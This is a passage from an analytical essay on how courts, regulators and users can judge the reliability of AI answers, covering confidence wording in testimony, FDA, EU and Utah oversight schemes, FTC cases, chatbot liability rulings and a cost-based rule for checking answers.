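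The tester must also elicit the model's confidence in the same way as the person who used it in the case. If the prosecutor spent an hour arguing with the model first, the study should include that kind of argument.

### What the jury may hear

Judges and officials already limit how human experts express certainty. The rule-makers' note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 warns forensic experts whose methods are subjective against claiming absolute certainty or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". It adds that the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. The note still allows such a phrase in areas of law that require it.

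Although the Justice Department objected to PCAST, it has similar standards for its own examiners. Its firearms examiners may not say that a bullet came from one gun to the exclusion of all others, claim a zero error rate, or cite the number of comparisons they have done as a measure of their accuracy. They may state a numerical probability only if suitable data support it. PCAST would also have barred words such as "negligible" and "minimal" for error rates. It quoted a judge, Catharine Easterly, who wrote that an examiner's certainty about marks on bullets had the same value as "the vision of a psychic".

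These limits could carry over to a language model with few changes:

- Nobody should tell the jury that the model said "certainly" or "clearly" unless a study has measured how often it is right when it uses that word.
- A percentage that the model states should stay out for the same reason. "I am 97% confident" is a numerical probability, and without a study there are no data behind it.
- The number of people who use the product shouldn't count as evidence of its accuracy.
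- Whoever presents the answer should give the measured error rate for that level of confidence, with its upper bound.

A witness could say that the model identified Lewis and labelled the answer "certain", that 4 of its 400 "certain" answers in a test on similar cases were wrong, and that the true error rate could be as high as 2.3%. This testimony is less dramatic than "Lewis was clearly directing the group", but it gives the jury much more information.

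The opposing party should be able to waive the limit on wording. A defence lawyer may want jurors to hear the word "clearly" in order to show that the model used it in 30 of its 40 wrong answers.

Toning down the wording won't be enough without the number. Mock jurors mostly ignored such changes in a firearms examiner's testimony, and people rely on an AI's plain answers about as much as on its emphatic ones. If a judge strikes "clearly" and the jury hears only that Lewis was directing the group, the jurors may be just as convinced.

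## What regulators and users can demand

A judge can refuse to hear an AI system's answer until someone has tested the system. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax bill has no judge to do this, and Birmingham's safety advisory group had none either. Other institutions do parts of the judge's job. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising.

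| Arrangement | Who must prove something | What they must prove | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on drug evidence | The drug company | The model is credible for one stated purpose | The FDA | Before the FDA relies on the output |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer | Suitable accuracy and workable human oversight | Mostly itself, in records that officials can inspect | Before sale |
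| Utah prescribing pilot | The company | Agreement with doctors and no serious harm | The state | Before each loosening of supervision |
| US advertising law | The advertiser | It had evidence for its claims | The FTC | Before advertising, though the FTC usually asks later |
| Lawsuits | The injured person | A false statement, fault and loss | A court | After the harm |

### Proof for a stated purpose

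Drug companies use AI to produce some of their evidence about new drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a January 2025 draft, proposes how they should show that this evidence is credible. Its aim is to "establish and assess the credibility of an AI model output" for a specific "context of use", meaning the job the model does in a particular decision (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025).

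The process has seven steps. The company states the question, defines the context of use and rates the risk. It then plans a test of the model, runs the test, reports the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

In one of the draft's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model is used to identify which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the choice is based only on the model, the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. If the model does badly in testing, the company can still use it alongside other evidence, so that the choice depends less on the model.

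A judge mostly has to admit an answer or exclude it, so the FDA's approach seems better suited to a source that is only moderately reliable.

The FDA's draft is not binding. *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs, still described it as a draft on 18 October. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of senior officials had left the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

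The FDA's plans for chatbots and other generative tools that count as medical devices are at an even earlier stage. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026), which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the framework would treat a tool as riskier the more directive it is and the worse the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Tools for patients might need tighter controls than tools for doctors, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

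### Accuracy and oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them suitably accurate and to state in the instructions how accurate they are and by what measure. These systems include software for screening job applicants and for helping police judge the reliability of evidence. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and for most high-risk uses the developer assesses its own compliance.

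Developers must also design these systems so that a human supervisor can understand their limits, watch for the tendency to rely on them too much, and overrule them. But the power to overrule helps only if the supervisor can tell when to use it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could reject any answer and still accepted many wrong ones. An accuracy figure for each kind of case and each level of stated confidence would help supervisors more, but the Act doesn't clearly require one.

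These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk category because their makers don't sell them for high-risk uses. A police force that used one to assess evidence might take on the developer's duties, since the Act can place them on whoever puts a general system to a high-risk use. A search about a football fixture would probably not count as a high-risk use.

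### Staged trust in Utah

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Utah is already trying something similar. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax particular state rules for a company while it collects data.

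On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to issue initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from approved treatments. It therefore can't invent a drug the way Copilot invented a match.

Supervision loosens in three stages, according to the company announcement quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month (each week, according to other reports), plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral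 to a doctor. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

A hundred patients is a small sample. If the doctors disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The safety target is an even weaker check, because if the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance among 500. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser mentioned more than 10,000 earlier test cases. Those would be much better evidence if outsiders could see how the company chose and scored them.

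Doctors' agreement with the AI doesn't establish that it's accurate, either, because a doctor who sees the AI's prescription first may approve one that she wouldn't have written. Utah could have some of the doctors write their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, for the same reason that the officer running a lineup shouldn't know who the suspect is.

The results also depend on how the state counts agreement. Another company, Doctronic, has been using AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. At the launch, its own data showed the AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors in the pilot agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, or 97% after a second doctor's review. Only the 97% figure would meet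 a 95% target. If the second doctor reviewed only the disputed cases, the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The drop from 99% to 91% is a good reason not to let a system skip a stage based on its maker's data, though it doesn't prove that the AI got worse. Doctors make mistakes too, and Doctronic may have used different cases for its own figure.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The department's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, lists no serious safety incidents after about three months and no robust evidence of benefits yet. It also lists some weaknesses that outside testers found by attacking the system.

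The state's reply is fair for the first stage but wouldn't work for the last. Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all 10. Reviewing more of the prescriptions the system is least sure about would catch more errors, provided its confidence tracks its accuracy.

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA permission.

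### Accuracy claims in advertisements

Most chatbots reach the public without anything like Utah's stages. But US law requires their makers to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before they advertise it.

DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop advertising its service as equivalent to a lawyer unless it has evidence.

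Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the tool was trained mainly on academic writing, and independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate. Random guessing would be about as accurate if half the texts were AI-written. The settlement required Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

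In both cases the FTC asked, as a judge would, for a test on the kind of work customers would use the product for. But it acted only after customers had paid. Advertising law also gives companies a reason to avoid stating accuracy figures. The FTC challenged Workado's claim of 98% accuracy, but it has much less to challenge when a chatbot gives fluent answers without an accuracy figure.

### Paying for a false answer

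In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow claims after travel.

Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. A tribunal in British Columbia understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held in 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

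The decision sensibly makes the company responsible for its chatbot's statements, at least when the chatbot is telling customers about the company's own policies. Air Canada wrote the policy and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against it. The maker of a general chatbot would find checking harder, because users ask about laws, illnesses and other organizations' policies. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

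OpenAI did better in a defamation case. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't recover damages. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT's warnings that it sometimes gives inaccurate information counted in OpenAI's favour, as did Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the output.

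Riehl was an unusually well-prepared reader. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) notes that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up and found the claim suspicious. Someone who knew nothing about the foundation might have believed the claim and repeated it. The ruling doesn't settle that situation, and it offers little guidance on users who lose money by believing a chatbot, as Moffatt did.

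### Selling expertise and disclaiming answers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company had suggested in the Walters case that its models' outputs can never really be considered fact because they are "probabilistic". Weather forecasts are probabilistic too, but we still expect forecasters to take care, and we hold them to their records.

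A company can advertise its AI as an expert and also warn that it makes mistakes without contradicting itself, since human experts make mistakes too. But the advertising makes every answer more believable, and a general warning doesn't help users find the wrong ones. The warning also shifts the losses from misplaced trust onto users, even though the company benefits from their trust.

Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, argued that the company wasn't negligent because it leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and goes to great effort to warn users about those that remain. This is relevant to whether OpenAI was careless, but users can't learn from it how often the answers are wrong.

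The company Nolla gets relief from some of Utah's rules on practising medicine. But under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs. Nolla also may not imply in its advertising that the state endorses it.

This would be too strict for a general chatbot. A company that had to pay for every wrong answer about medicine or law would probably stop answering such questions, including the many it gets right. The rule makes sense when a company chooses a narrow job, charges for it and can test it. For everything else, courts could give more weight to specific warnings that users can act on, such as "This model was wrong on 12% of questions about state tax law."

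### When to accept, check or ignore an answer

Users can't order a validation study, but they can do a rough version of the regulator's sum. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $G$ the gain from acting on a right answer, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong one, and $C$ the cost of a check that always finds the truth. The average results are:

$$\text{accept} = (1-p)G - pL$$

$$\text{check} = (1-p)G - C$$

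Ignoring the answer gains and loses nothing. Checking is better than accepting when $pL$ is greater than $C$, and better than ignoring when $(1-p)G$ is greater than $C$.

Suppose a model tells you that you qualify for a tax deduction worth $300. If it is wrong, the tax authority will take back the $300, and the penalty and trouble will cost you another $1,200. An accountant would settle the question for $100. Take the imaginary model that labelled its answers "certain", "probable" or "possible" and had a measured error rate for each label.

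| Label | Error rate | Accept | Check for $100 | Check for $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1% | $285 | $197 | $47 |
| Probable | 7.3% | $190 | $178 | $28 |
| Possible | 30% | −$150 | $110 | −$40 |

A user does best to accept a "certain" answer without paying the accountant, and to pay for a check if the answer is only "possible". If the accountant charges $250, the user does better to ignore the "possible" answer, because accepting it and checking it both lose money on average.

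Whether to check the "probable" answer is a close call. Its true error rate could be as high as 12%. At that rate, checking it for $100 would be worth $164, compared with $120 for accepting it unchecked, so a cautious person would check.

If you knew only the model's average error rate of 5%, accepting would look better than checking every time, and you would lose an average of $150 on each "possible" answer.

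Few chatbots come with a table like this. But you can still work out how low the error rate would have to be. With a $100 check and a $1,200 loss, checking pays if such answers are wrong more than one time in twelve. This suggests a short procedure:

1. Estimate what acting on a wrong answer would cost, and whether you could undo it.
2. Find the cheapest check that doesn't depend on the same model.
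3. Divide the cost of the check by the cost of the error. Check if answers like this one are wrong more often than that.
4. If you don't know how often they are wrong, check. If you can't, act on the answer only if you could live with its being wrong.

Checking the West Ham match meant looking at a fixture list. If that takes £2 of someone's time and the error does £20,000 of damage to the force, the check pays for itself even if Copilot is wrong only once in 10,000 answers.

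Real checks also miss some errors. A check that catches only half of them is worth half as much, so in the tax example it would be worthwhile only if more than one answer in six were wrong. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" may make things worse, since it can lead a model to abandon a right answer. And people should not rely on averages when the loss would ruin them.

### People with no expert to ask

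Strict requirements can keep help from people who have nowhere else to get it. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036, and survey data showing that new patients in major cities wait about 26 days on average for an appointment. Nolla's chief executive says AI will matter most when it reaches people who would otherwise get no care. Device makers have similar worries about the FDA's plans. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is either too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

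They are right that the fair comparison is with what people would do otherwise. Someone who can't see a dermatologist may otherwise do nothing. In the tax example, a person who could never afford an accountant still gains $285 on average by accepting a "certain" answer.

But the same person loses $150 on average by accepting a "possible" one. People with no expert to ask can't check the answer, so they depend more than anyone else on somebody having measured the error rate. The lack of a doctor doesn't make a chatbot a reliable substitute. In the largest of the medical experiments, which tested older models, chatbot users did no better than the control group.

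The developer can do the measuring once for everybody, and patients can get prescriptions before it is finished. Nolla's first 100 patients get theirs while doctors check the system. Some experts who accept AI prescribing in principle still want standards comparable to those for human doctors (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Such standards may be stricter than the risk justifies for acne cream, because a wrong choice usually means irritated skin and another month of spots. But someone with chest pain could die if a chatbot tells them to sleep it off, and the mistake is harder to correct when no doctor is nearby.
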